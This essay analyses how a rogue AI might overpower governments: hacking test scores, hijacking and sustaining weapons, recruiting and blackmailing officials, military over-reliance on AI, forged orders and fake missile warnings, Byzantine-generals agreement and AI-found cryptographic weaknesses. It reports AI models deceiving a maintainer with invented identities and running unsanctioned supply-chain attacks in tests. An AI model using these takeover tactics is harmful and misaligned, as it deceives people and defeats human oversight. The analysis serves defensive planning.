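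In September, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) listed gaining access to real-world systems and hiding its actions among the things AI would have to do much better before people could lose control of it. On Irregular's scores, GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking in but hardly any better at hiding. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average scores on short challenges of 100% for simulated network attacks and 100% for finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. GPT-6.2 Astra is newer and might do better.

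Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This conclusion is somewhat at odds with OpenAI's "critical" rating of the model. OpenAI uses that rating for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. AISI said its results supported the rating. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as hardened, since Zero Energy followed many recommended practices but had nobody on guard.

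### From a company network to a power station

Industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery in factories and power stations, are somewhat closer to weapons than a company's research division is. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to beat AISI's simulation of such a system, succeeding in 3 of 10 tries. Geller (2026), in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*, reports flaws in real internet-connected devices and treats them as a sign of how weak critical infrastructure still is.

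AISI's *Incident Report*, published after AI agents targeted real people and organisations during one of the institute's tests, calls standard cyber hygiene the most effective response. The institute thinks these basics matter more as AI advances, and it advises organisations to be careful with code from outside.

The Zero Energy results don't contradict this advice, although the models got into a network with better defences than AISI's earlier ones. Good practice also includes setting up the router correctly and having somebody respond to alarms, and neither was done at Zero Energy. After the test, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience. But a government can't infer from advice for organisations facing today's agents whether the same measures would stop a superintelligence.

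Some weapons, such as rifles and artillery shells, cannot be hacked because they have no network connection. A military can also keep the controls of its most dangerous weapons on separate systems and require two people to act together to fire them. An AI would then have to deceive the crew, perhaps with a forged order, or persuade them to act.

### Repairs, fuel and factories

Hijacked weapons also wear out. Drones need charging, vehicles need fuel, and both need spare parts and somebody to fit them. Suppose an AI seizes 1,000 military drones and loses 5% of those remaining each day to crashes, breakdowns and enemy fire. After 30 days it has about 215 left, and after 60 days about 46. Its force is strongest on the day it seizes the drones, so it would have to win quickly or find people to do the maintenance.

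Robots might eventually do this work, which would make RAND's fourth requirement much easier to meet, but someone would have to build them first. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how advanced AI might cause large-scale suffering, sorts weapons by how soon AI could make them more dangerous. It puts cyberattacks and biological weapons in the near term, partly because much of the work involves software. Autonomous drones and faster weapons research come later, and nanoweapons and weapons in orbit later still.

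How much manufacturing slows an AI down depends mainly on how fast its production can grow. An AI that starts with 1,000 robots will have about a million after ten doublings, which would take ten years if the robots and their factories double in number every year, or ten months if they double every month. Ordinary industry is much closer to doubling every year. Bostrom's superintelligence would avoid this delay by inventing weapons that are quick and cheap to build, but nobody knows whether such weapons are possible.

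Factories would also give the government a target that is easier to find than copies of an AI hidden on thousands of computers, because a plant that takes in steel and sends out robots is easy to see and bomb. Large-scale production would be hard to keep secret. In one of the RAND team's extinction scenarios, an AI would have to organise the manufacture of a few hundred million tonnes of powerful greenhouse gases without international monitors noticing.

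An AI acting alone would probably find it easier to do sudden damage than to keep up a war. It could do more if people supplied labour and factories, either because it had recruited them or because they thought it was on their side.

### Getting people to act for it

An AI that wants human help needs a way to reach people, something to offer or threaten them with, and some confidence that they won't report it. Reaching people is easy, since many already take instructions from clients and managers they have never met. A capable AI could earn the money to pay them by doing ordinary work online. The people it hired wouldn't need to know that their employer was an AI or what their work was for. Others might help knowingly, such as a company or faction that hoped to use the AI against the state.

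An AI has already tried to deceive a real person with false identities. During an AISI test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The model had internet access, and filters against misuse were off. The maintainer refused, and AISI's incident report found no evidence of real-world harm.

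Other models have behaved in similar ways in simulations. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks tamper with software that other people then install. These findings are evidence that some models will take harmful shortcuts without orders. They are much weaker evidence that an AI could recruit people to use violence, because shooting at a police officer, unlike approving a piece of code, doesn't look like routine work.

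Blackmail reverses the usual relationship between a state and the people it controls. The AI has to find out what its victim values, such as a reputation, a job or a child. The victim can't threaten the AI in the same way, and may not know that the blackmailer is an AI. Vermeer and colleagues add that hijacked robots could follow or threaten senior officials and their families, so an AI could threaten to do more than leak secrets.

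An official who gives a blackmailing AI one password has given it a second secret to use against them, and can reasonably expect further demands. Governments can also make it easier to refuse. If officials who report a threat keep their jobs and get protection for their families, the AI has less to threaten them with.

Secrecy becomes harder as the number of helpers grows. Suppose each person an AI approaches has a 2% chance of going to the police. If it approaches five people, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. With 50 people it rises to 64%, and with 200 to 98%. An AI could reduce the damage by telling each helper very little, so that an informer could reveal only a small part of the plan, but it would be harder to organise complicated work among people who didn't know what they were working on.

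The calculation depends on helpers deciding independently and the police taking their reports seriously, and neither is certain. People who share a grievance may protect each other, and a police force that receives thousands of false reports about rogue AIs may miss a true one. Still, human helpers are a weakness in the plan, because states know how to deal with human opponents. Police can arrest them, offer them a deal or follow them to the computers they have rented.

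### When militaries hand over the force themselves

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra suggests how an AI could come to control weapons without stealing them. She expects that people will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI, just as the police needed cars to catch criminals who had them.

To some extent, software developers already have to use AI to find and fix flaws in important programs fast enough, because AI can find so many of them. Cotra expects the same pressure elsewhere. If AI makes fraud faster and harder to spot, auditors may need AI to follow it. If intelligent drones can hunt down anyone, police may need drones and AI surveillance to prevent murders. Eventually, she argues, every country's military would depend wholly on AI to defend the country against other militaries run by AI.

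An AI that the military has given access to its weapons avoids almost all the difficulties of hijacking them. The military buys the fuel and pays the mechanics, and the government funds the factory, so the AI doesn't need to build one in secret. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the RAND study similarly found that AI was unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, but could do considerable damage if people programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions.

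This would end in a takeover only if the AI's goals also conflicted with those of the people it serves, people failed to discover this in time, and they couldn't take back control once they did. Cotra thinks training could easily give these systems incentives to undermine human control. She also expects different countries to train their systems in broadly similar ways, so a fault in one could turn up in the others, and buying from several suppliers might not help much.

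We have better evidence for the pressure to depend on AI than for the takeover. The UK government has run a pilot using advanced AI models to find flaws in its own code before attackers do. The pilot's organisers report that people still have to decide which findings matter and get the repairs made. They plan to extend the pilot to more departments. As AI finds flaws faster, this human work will become the slowest part of the process, and there will be a good argument for letting AI do more of it.

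In war the argument would be harder to resist. Suppose an attack on a country's air defences takes two minutes and an officer needs ten minutes to understand what is happening. The military can let its AI respond without her, or it can wait for her approval and lose the air defences. If it has her approve the AI's recommendation within the two minutes, a human is formally in charge but has no time to check whether the recommendation is right.

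*Converging Risks* (2026), a report from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends stricter approval for more dangerous uses of AI, to keep human control meaningful. It also recommends independent reviews, logs of what the AI did and tests of how well people work with it. These measures are sensible for decisions that can wait, but they help less in the air defence example, because a log shows the officer what went wrong only after it has happened.

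However, people can use AI for a task without giving up control. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who delegate can keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to change the arrangement. A military could let AI shoot down incoming missiles while keeping it away from weapons that can strike another country. It could also train its staff to work without AI and hold exercises to measure how much worse they perform.

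Cotra would presumably reply that rivals make it dangerous to switch off a military AI. If a country can fight at 80% of its strength without AI, its generals can risk switching off a system they distrust. If it can manage only 10%, and a hostile neighbour's AI is still running, switching the system off could mean losing a war that day. The generals might reasonably leave it on and hope their suspicions were wrong. Each country's dependence on AI makes it more dangerous for the others to stop depending on it, so an agreement to keep some weapons under slower, human control would help all of them, provided they could check whether the others were keeping to it.

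No military is known to have reached the 10% stage. Cotra is forecasting where competition leads, and governments could stop well short of that point, though they might also give up control gradually without anyone deciding to. If they did go that far, generals trying to disconnect the AI would face another difficulty, because their order would probably travel over networks the AI was defending.

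## How would distrust of electronic messages weaken a government?

Suppose a general no longer trusts a military AI and emails technicians at a data centre an order to disconnect it. The order will work only if the AI can't read it first, nobody changes it on the way, the technicians can tell that it came from her, and it reaches them in time. Engineers call these four properties secrecy, integrity, authentication and availability.

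A message can have some of these properties and lack others. A friend's handwriting authenticates a postcard, but anyone who handles the card can read it. Encryption can keep a call secret even when the caller is a stranger who claims to be a minister, so it does little on its own to stop impostors. Integrity and authentication usually go together, because knowing who wrote an order isn't much use if somebody has altered it since.

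A digital signature provides those two. The general keeps a secret number, her private key, and gives everybody a matching public key. Her computer condenses the order into a much shorter number, called a hash, which would almost certainly change if anyone changed a word of the order, and then uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. Only the general can make this signature, but anybody can use the public key to check it against the order.

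RSA, a widely used signature method, can be worked out by hand if the numbers are tiny. Suppose the general's public key is the pair 55 and 3, her private key is 27, and the hash of her order is 2. She raises 2 to the 27th power, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder, 18, as her signature. A technician cubes 18 to get 5,832, divides by 55 and gets a remainder of 2. That matches the hash, so he accepts the order. If somebody had changed the order so that its hash became 3, the signature would no longer match. A forger could find a matching signature by trying every number up to 54, but real keys typically replace 55 with a number more than 600 digits long.

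The signature doesn't keep the order secret or help it arrive. It also can't show that the general meant what she signed, since somebody may have deceived or blackmailed her.

### How trust fails

| What goes wrong | What the technicians receive | Does checking signatures help? |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody breaks the mathematics | A forged order with a valid signature | No |
| Somebody steals a key or takes over a device | A forged order with a valid signature, or a screen that wrongly reports one | Not until the owner finds out and cancels the key |
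| Somebody imitates the general | A convincing call or message with no signature | Yes, if the technicians refuse unsigned orders |
| Somebody floods the channel | The real order among thousands of fakes | Yes, if they can check fast enough |
| Somebody cuts the channel | Nothing | No |

Breaking the mathematics would do the most damage, because it would affect everyone who used the same method and the forgeries would look perfect. In the example, anyone who notices that 55 is 5 × 11 can work out the general's private key in a few minutes. RSA depends on nobody being able to factor very large numbers in the same way. A break is more plausible than it used to be, because OpenAI and Anthropic have told the US government about weaknesses their AI found in cryptography, though they say these pose no immediate threat to the public.

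A compromised device can deceive anyone who relies on it, whereas a stolen key affects only its owner. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI in a nuclear command system that shows its operators logs of secure authentications and confirmations from an ally, while its own decisions gradually move towards a launch. The operators are not at fault, because the AI controls the screen on which they check the signatures.

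An attacker can impersonate someone without breaking encryption or hacking into a computer. *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, summarises a July 2025 roundtable of fifty experts. They expected AI to help defenders find and repair software flaws, but also to improve attacks that exploit human trust. One participant thought defenders would close software holes faster than attackers could exploit them, but said "we are much weaker against social vectors". If that is right, better software security will push attackers towards impersonating people.

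Attackers can also take over a trusted channel. The Cipher Brief's *When Deepfakes Become Doctrine* describes how a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards hijacked streaming services in the United Arab Emirates, Britain and Canada and broadcast a fake newscast with an AI-generated presenter. Viewers trusted these services, so they had little reason to question the broadcast.

### Fake officials in 2025 and 2026

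By early July 2025, someone posing as the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had contacted at least three foreign ministers, a senator and a governor by text, voicemail and the messaging app Signal. An official quoted in *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio* (Lee, 2025) called the hoaxes unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated". Another impostor had already posed as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, apparently after obtaining the contacts in her phone. Some people who answered those calls heard a voice like hers, though the calls did not come from her number.

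In spring 2025, the FBI first warned about messages impersonating senior U.S. officials and said the campaign had begun that April. Its December alert, *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), traced the activity back to 2023, so some impostors had been active for more than a year before the first public warning. They typically open with a subject the target knows well and quickly move the conversation to an encrypted app. Then they may ask for money, copies of a passport, or a code that gives them access to the target's contacts. Some ask about trade and security negotiations. The FBI advises people to find the official's number themselves and call it.

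A fake video conference in Singapore did more harm. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026), a scammer posing as the cabinet secretary invited the victim to a meeting about the Strait of Hormuz. Singapore's prime minister and president, Canada's foreign minister and others appeared to attend, and the fake prime minister acknowledged the victim's attendance in his closing remarks. A fake lawyer then asked the victim for money. The South China Morning Post's *How a victim lost US$3.8 million in Singapore deepfake Zoom scam* reports that one victim lost at least S$4.9 million (US$3.8 million). The police found that the speakers' lips didn't match their words and that all the sound came from a single account, so even a fairly clumsy forgery could work.

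In October 2026 Mexican authorities arrested a former treasurer of Michoacán state, along with his wife, his children and a bodyguard. They suspect the group of using AI voice clones to extort large sums from judges, governors and employees of the presidency, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Mexico busts extortion network that used AI to clone VIP voices* (2026).

Impostors can also deceive people without AI. In November 2026 The Intercept reported that two Russian pranksters had posed as Rustem Umerov, the head of Ukraine's foreign intelligence service, and talked to three of OpenAI's national security staff about arming Ukraine. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Staff Fooled by Russian Pranksters* (2026) summarises the report. The fake Umerov seems to have kept his camera off for the whole 17-minute call. Two of the three staff had held high-level posts in the US Defense Department, and both said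 they had met Umerov before.

One of the pranksters said that they had first approached a senior Ukrainian official in San Francisco, who believed them and offered to arrange the meeting. By the time OpenAI's staff joined the call, a real official had vouched for the caller. An AI could do the same by deceiving one junior person with good connections, who would then introduce it to others. The FBI lists introductions to a target's associates among the things that impostors request.

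None of these impostors is known to have got a soldier to carry out a military order. Most wanted money or information, and the attempt on the foreign ministers failed. But the impostors were people using ordinary tools, and some of their victims had far more experience of diplomacy and security than a data centre technician would.

### Forged messages in a nuclear crisis

Nuclear powers protect their launch orders with codes and procedures that make them hard to fake, so an impostor would find it easier to fake a reason for giving the order. A leader deciding whether her country is under attack relies on phone calls, videos, satellite pictures and news reports, and much of this information has no digital signature.

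The pranksters who fooled OpenAI's staff have also shown how easily a stranger can get a call through to a head of state. On the night in November 2022 when a missile fell on the Polish village of Przewodów, President Andrzej Duda was calling other leaders. Between calls, his staff connected him to a fake Emmanuel Macron, and Duda spent seven and a half minutes assuring the caller that he didn't want war with Russia, according to 红星新闻 (Red Star News) in *两名俄罗斯人冒充乌情报局长，与OpenAI高管对话，大谈提供军事AI可能* (2026). Duda's office confirmed the call. The call did no known harm, but a hostile caller could have told Duda that France had proof Russia had fired the missile.

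Herbert Lin, a researcher at Stanford University, has studied how AI could make this worse. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) lists his three hypothetical crises: one over Taiwan, one between the United States and North Korea, and one that begins with a NATO exercise in Europe. In passages reprinted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026), Lin argues that fake recordings, eyewitness accounts and satellite data would mislead and also use up analysts' time just when leaders need answers quickly, because analysts have to treat every plausible report as possibly true.

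*Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat* (Drollette, 2026) pairs Lin's scenarios with a real crisis. In October 2022 Russia falsely claimed that Ukraine was about to set off a "dirty bomb", a device that scatters radioactive material. The political scientist Polina Sinovets argues that Vladimir Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to spread the claim. In her view, he wanted to intimidate Ukraine and its allies while 20,000 to 30,000 Russian troops withdrew across the Dnipro, and to justify in advance any use of a tactical nuclear weapon.

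A sceptical officer can stop a false alarm. In 1983 a Soviet early warning system reported an American missile attack, but the supervisor on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false. *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher, 2025) argues that the potential for such accidents is as high now as it was then. Petrov later explained that the system had shown only five missiles, and a real first strike would have involved many more. An AI that had read about Petrov would know to fake hundreds of missiles to make a false attack more convincing.

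This research consists mostly of scenarios and analogies, and some experience suggests otherwise. The Lowy Institute describes India and Pakistan fighting in May 2025 amid AI-generated half-truths, yet the fighting stopped without either side using a nuclear weapon. Two governments that want to avoid nuclear war can do so despite a lot of false information. But an AI that understood both governments well could choose its fakes more carefully than propagandists do.

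### Why a few forgeries can be enough

An officer who receives an order can make two mistakes: obeying a forgery or ignoring a genuine order. Let p be the chance that the order is forged, F the harm from obeying a forgery, and G the harm from ignoring a genuine order. She should refuse if

p × F > (1 − p) × G

Suppose 1% of the orders an officer receives are forged. If an order is to move some fuel trucks, obeying a forgery is about as bad as ignoring a genuine order, so she should obey. If the order is to fire on a building in her own country, obeying a forgery might be 500 times as bad as ignoring a genuine order. If ignoring a genuine order counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.01 × 500 = 5 from obeying and 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 from refusing. She should refuse, even though the order is 99% likely to be genuine. To get her to obey, her superiors would have to bring the chance of forgery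 below about 0.2%.

People are most suspicious of the orders that would do the most harm if they were fake, and these include most orders to use force. An AI therefore doesn't have to forge most of a government's messages to weaken it. The army might hesitate while routine paperwork carried on almost as normal.

Checking takes time as well. Suppose a ministry has enough staff to confirm 40 orders an hour by telephone and normally receives 30. If an AI sends 100 fake orders an hour, the backlog grows by 90 an hour. After three hours, 270 orders are waiting, and a genuine order that arrives then will wait nearly seven hours. Computers can check signatures much faster, so flooding does the most damage where people have to use their judgement.

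Doubt also gives people an excuse. Sounding Out! points out that once anyone's voice can be cloned, anyone can disown a real recording. Its example is the Russian music producer Iosif Prigozhin, who faced a backlash over a call in which he allegedly criticised the Kremlin. An officer who doesn't want to carry out an order could say she thought it was fake, and a court martial would find it hard to prove otherwise.

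Some soldiers already use bad communications as an excuse not to follow orders. RBC-Ukraine's *Playing mute* (2026) reports a claim by Ukrainian military intelligence that Russian troops have stopped answering the radio to avoid orders to join suicidal assaults. Ukraine has an interest in saying so, but the behaviour is plausible. Weber thought officials should carry out even orders they disagree with. Governments can enforce this much more easily when officials can't deny having received the orders.

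### Two generals and an unreliable messenger

Computer scientists have studied how far messages can produce agreement when some are lost or some senders lie. The simplest version is the two generals problem. Two generals are camped on opposite sides of an enemy city, and they will win only if they attack together. They can communicate only by sending messengers, whom the enemy may capture on their way past the city.

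The first general sends a message proposing to attack at dawn. She can't risk attacking until she knows it arrived, so she waits for a reply. The second general sends one, but now he can't risk attacking until he knows his reply arrived. If she confirms it, she has the same worry about her confirmation.

Sending more messages never solves this. If some exchange of messages could guarantee a joint attack, there would be a shortest one that did. The enemy might capture the last messenger in that exchange. The general who sent him couldn't tell, so she would attack either way. Since the plan guarantees a joint attack, the other general would also have to attack whether or not the message arrived. The last message would then be unnecessary, and the exchange without it would also work, which contradicts the assumption that this was the shortest.

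The result rules out certainty, but the generals can get close to it. If each messenger has a 50% chance of getting through, sending ten with the same message gives a 99.9% chance that at least one will arrive. The problem becomes serious when an opponent can cut every channel at once, because sending more messengers then doesn't help.

### When some of the officials are lying

In the Byzantine generals problem, by contrast, every message arrives, but some of the generals are traitors. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), asked how a commander could send an order so that all the loyal lieutenants do the same thing, and follow the order if the commander is loyal. A "traitor" can be anyone whose messages are unreliable, including a loyal minister whose account an AI has taken over.

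Suppose a defence minister orders two base commanders, Ames and Boyd, to disconnect the AI at their bases, and each tells the other what he has heard. Ames receives "disconnect" from the minister, but Boyd tells him that the minister said "leave it on". Ames can't tell whether Boyd is lying or the minister sent them different orders, because he sees the same messages in both cases.

If the minister is loyal, Ames has to obey her. Since he can't tell whether she is, he has to disconnect the AI whenever she tells him to. For the same reason, Boyd has to leave the AI on whenever she tells him to. A treacherous minister can then send them different orders so that one base disconnects its AI while the other leaves its AI running, and no procedure the three of them could follow would prevent this.

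A fourth official makes the problem solvable. The minister sends her order to Ames, Boyd and a third commander, Cole. Each commander tells the other two what he heard, then follows the majority of the three reports. If Cole is the traitor, Ames has "disconnect" from the minister, "disconnect" from Boyd and "leave it on" from Cole, so he disconnects, and so does Boyd. If the minister is the traitor, she might send "disconnect" to Ames and Boyd and "leave it on" to Cole. The three loyal commanders then all have the same three reports, two of which say "disconnect", so they all disconnect.

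In general, a group with f traitors needs at least 3f + 1 members to reach agreement, so more than two-thirds must be loyal. A group with two traitors needs seven members, and one with ten traitors needs 31. The number of messages grows even faster. With Lamport and his colleagues' method, four officials exchange 9 messages to cope with one traitor, seven exchange 156 to cope with two, and ten exchange 3,609 to cope with three. Later methods need fewer messages, but a cabinet that had to work this way by telephone would make few decisions in a day.

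Signatures that nobody can forge remove the two-thirds limit. If the minister signs her orders, the commanders can pass on the signed copies. When she is loyal, Boyd can't produce a signed order to leave the AI on, so Ames knows that Boyd is lying. When she has sent both orders, Ames and Boyd each end up with two contradictory orders signed with her key. They know that either she signed both or someone else used her key, and both can follow the default they agreed on beforehand. Signed orders work with any number of traitors.

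The loyal officials will then act together, but not necessarily well. If they choose a plan by majority vote, the loyal members have to outnumber the traitors, so a group with f traitors needs at least 2f + 1 members. A summary of Pease, Shostak and Lamport's *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* gives the same number for systems that use digital signatures.

An AI that could forge the signatures of loyal officials would bring back the two-thirds limit. It might also defeat the slower method that works without signatures, which assumes that every message arrives intact and that the recipient knows who sent it. Ames has to know that he is talking to Boyd, even if he doesn't know whether to believe him. An AI that can imitate Boyd's voice on the telephone, or control the line between the two bases, breaks that assumption. The officials would need some contact that the AI couldn't fake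 before they could use even the slower method.

### How much does checking help?

Suppose half of all incoming orders are forged. An official can check each order in several ways, such as calling the sender's office, asking a colleague who was in the room, or sending somebody to ask in person. Each check catches 90% of forgeries and never rejects a genuine order.

Out of 2,000 orders, 1,000 are forged. The first check lets through 100 forgeries, the second 10 of those and the third 1, while all 1,000 genuine orders pass. An order that has passed all three checks therefore has a 1 in 1,001 chance of being forged, or about 0.1%, which is low enough for the officer deciding whether to fire on a building to obey it. After only two checks the chance would be about 1%, and she should still refuse.

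The calculation works only if the checks are independent. If all three run through one telephone system that an AI controls, the AI can answer every call and confirm every forgery. All 1,000 forgeries then pass along with the 1,000 genuine orders, so the chance that an order is forged is still one half, even though the official will feel much more confident.

In reality she might not know whether the system was compromised. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it is. On average, about 51 of the 1,000 forgeries would pass all three checks, and an order that passes would have nearly a 5% chance of being forged, almost 50 times the chance with independent checks. Adding seven more checks on the same system would barely change the figure, because the remaining risk comes almost entirely from the system they share.

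Fraudsters already exploit trust in electronic messages. *Scammers Posed as a Bank CEO and Cloned a Lawyer's Voice* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that someone posing as a bank's chief executive on WhatsApp and a clone of a lawyer's voice helped persuade the Italian bank Fideuram to transfer $108 million. About €36 million of it is still missing. *Authorities accuse trio of using AI deepfakes to defraud $129M from businesses* (Kapko, 2026) describes three men accused of impersonating both chief executives and lawyers. A message from a second person confirms nothing if the same criminals are impersonating both people.

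### Could a government manage without electronic messages?

The pessimistic argument is that a government would stop working if it couldn't trust its messages. Officials would wait for confirmation that never came, some units would act on forged orders, and others would use the confusion to do as they liked.

The best reply is that states existed for thousands of years before the telegraph. Rulers sent letters by horse and ship, and their officials often had to act without instructions. On 8 January 1815, British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans two weeks after their negotiators had signed a peace treaty in Ghent, because the news hadn't yet crossed the Atlantic. Many soldiers died as a result, but neither government fell.

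Governments can also prepare people to act without fresh orders. In March 2022 somebody broadcast a fake video in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, appeared to surrender. Fortune (2022) reported that it failed to convince Ukrainian soldiers, partly because their government had already warned them not to believe such a message. A standing order like this works however good the forgery is, because it tells soldiers to ignore the message whether or not the video looks real.

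Standing orders can even require action against an attacker when no message arrives. If technicians have orders to cut the power unless an officer meets them in person by noon, an AI gains nothing by disconnecting their telephone line. Similarly, the generals in the Byzantine generals problem need a default order because a treacherous commander may send none.

The Soviet Union applied this idea to nuclear weapons. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes Dead Hand, a system meant to respond if it detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it had also lost its link to the leadership, it would pass the authority to launch to a more junior official in a protected bunker, on the assumption that the leaders were dead. An enemy therefore couldn't prevent retaliation by killing the leaders. But anyone who could fake an explosion and cut the link could have left that official to decide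 whether to launch.

A government that lets distant officials use their own judgement also can't easily stop them when they abuse it. The Spanish governor who tried to arrest Cortés, for example, failed. An AI looking for human allies would find it easier to recruit a commander who no longer expected to hear from his superiors.

Early governments also had opponents who communicated as slowly as they did. A courier who drives at 60 kilometres an hour needs ten hours to take an order 600 kilometres, and another ten to bring back the reply. That might be fast enough to keep order in a province or collect taxes, but it would be far too slow to shut down data centres across a country before an AI could copy itself elsewhere. Modern governments have also lost many of the clerks, paper files and habits that made the old methods work, and would have to rebuild that system during the emergency.

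Distrust of electronic messages probably wouldn't destroy a government by itself. It would take away speed and coordination, which a government fighting a rogue AI would need more than most governments do. The damage would be smaller if officials had set up standing orders and trusted channels in advance.

### Would the AI have the same problem?

These results also apply to a rogue AI that has to coordinate across many computers. Lamport and his colleagues used generals to illustrate a problem in designing reliable computer systems. However intelligent they are, two copies of an AI can't be certain they agree if somebody may cut the line between them. Among three copies that can't sign their messages, the two loyal ones can't guarantee agreement if the third is a traitor.

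If defenders capture a computer running one copy of the AI, they may be able to read its keys and send messages in its name. The other copies would then have to decide whether an instruction to move to a new server came from another copy or from the police. If the AI had broken the mathematics behind common digital signatures, its copies couldn't rely on those signatures either, although it could give them shared secret codes before they separated.

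In other ways, coordination would be much easier for the AI than for a government. Its copies could exchange 3,609 messages in a few seconds without getting tired or confused. Copies with the same weights and instructions might also make the same choice without communicating, much as two soldiers with the same standing orders would. A copy is also less likely than a human official to disobey out of fear or a wish to go home.

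If the AI relied on human helpers, many of the difficulties would return. The helpers would know it only through its messages, so police could imitate it at least as easily as it imitates a minister. They could send false instructions, or arrange a meeting and arrest whoever turned up. A network failure would also disrupt the AI more than the government. Officials can meet in person and recognise each other, but copies of an AI on separate computers can't communicate without a connection or somebody to carry their messages.

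## Can officials keep a channel they can trust?

On 2 December 2026, US officials announced that AI had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects electronic messages. The announcement came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, together with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director. They wrote that American AI companies had "disclosed discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use", but that recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to it. That wording rules out a sudden collapse of internet security, but it would still be true if an attacker could break a few valuable keys.

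The same day, the NSA told the owners of classified and military systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, meaning encryption and signature methods designed to resist quantum computers. Quantum computers could one day factor the huge numbers that RSA relies on. The NSA called the new discoveries and quantum computing together "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the agency also told operators to find and remove several older methods, including some that many websites and software makers use, though it didn't say that anyone had broken them. For systems that can't switch yet, it suggested larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with a 3,072-bit number (about 925 digits).

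Anthropic (2026) gave more detail on 5 December in a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. They don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, and the companies said they "aren't an immediate threat to the public". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of Britain's NCSC, also saw no immediate threat but confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

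The companies and governments haven't named the algorithms, explained the attacks or said how much computing power an attacker would need. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the unofficial hints. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a well-regarded cryptographic library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that ordinary computers might be able to attack 256-bit elliptic curves, which do much the same job as RSA with shorter keys. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that somebody had "broken" one such curve, P-256. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thinks people are reading too much into the advisories.

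Cryptographers can call a curve "broken" even when the attack is too slow to use. The best publicly known attack on P-256 with an ordinary computer takes roughly 2¹²⁸ steps, and they would call the curve broken if somebody found one that took 2¹⁰⁰. That would be 268 million times faster, but a computer doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. The same computer would need about 20 minutes for an attack that took 2⁷⁰ steps. The public has no way of knowing where in that range the discovery falls, or whether it concerns P-256 at all.

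The NSA also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop the research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency, according to a New York Times report relayed by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that it is unclear whether all the companies complied. He adds that the companies haven't cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. The NSA has since said it isn't slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their statement. They said they had restricted access to the findings, and argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

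A government worried about forged orders should care most about signatures. Spies can record encrypted messages today and read them after a later breakthrough, and the NSA says adversaries are already collecting them. But if someone learns to forge a signature in 2030, that won't affect an order an officer checked and acted on in 2026, so the government has until forgery becomes possible to change methods. It may not know when that happens, because a rogue AI that found a weakness would have strong reason to hide it.

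Many devices accept a software update only if it carries the manufacturer's signature. Some manufacturers build the method for checking signatures permanently into a chip, so it can't be changed later. Anyone who could forge the signature could install their own software on the device for as long as it stayed in service. The NSA warns that owners may have to replace such hardware.

### Anthropic's published results on lattices

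Much of the alarm came from people confusing the secret weaknesses with research that Anthropic had published on 30 November. The two companies say that research is unrelated. It concerned lattices, which are regular grids of points. On graph paper, anyone can find the grid point nearest to a pencil mark, but nobody knows a fast general method for doing this in hundreds of dimensions. Two of the new post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on this kind of problem being hard. They use lattices with a repeating structure, which keeps the keys short but might also give an attacker something to exploit.

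Anthropic's model found a new attack on some structured lattices, but the attack did not break either standard. Outside cryptographers quoted in ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026) called the attack's scale "galactic". They said it needs a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far out of reach.

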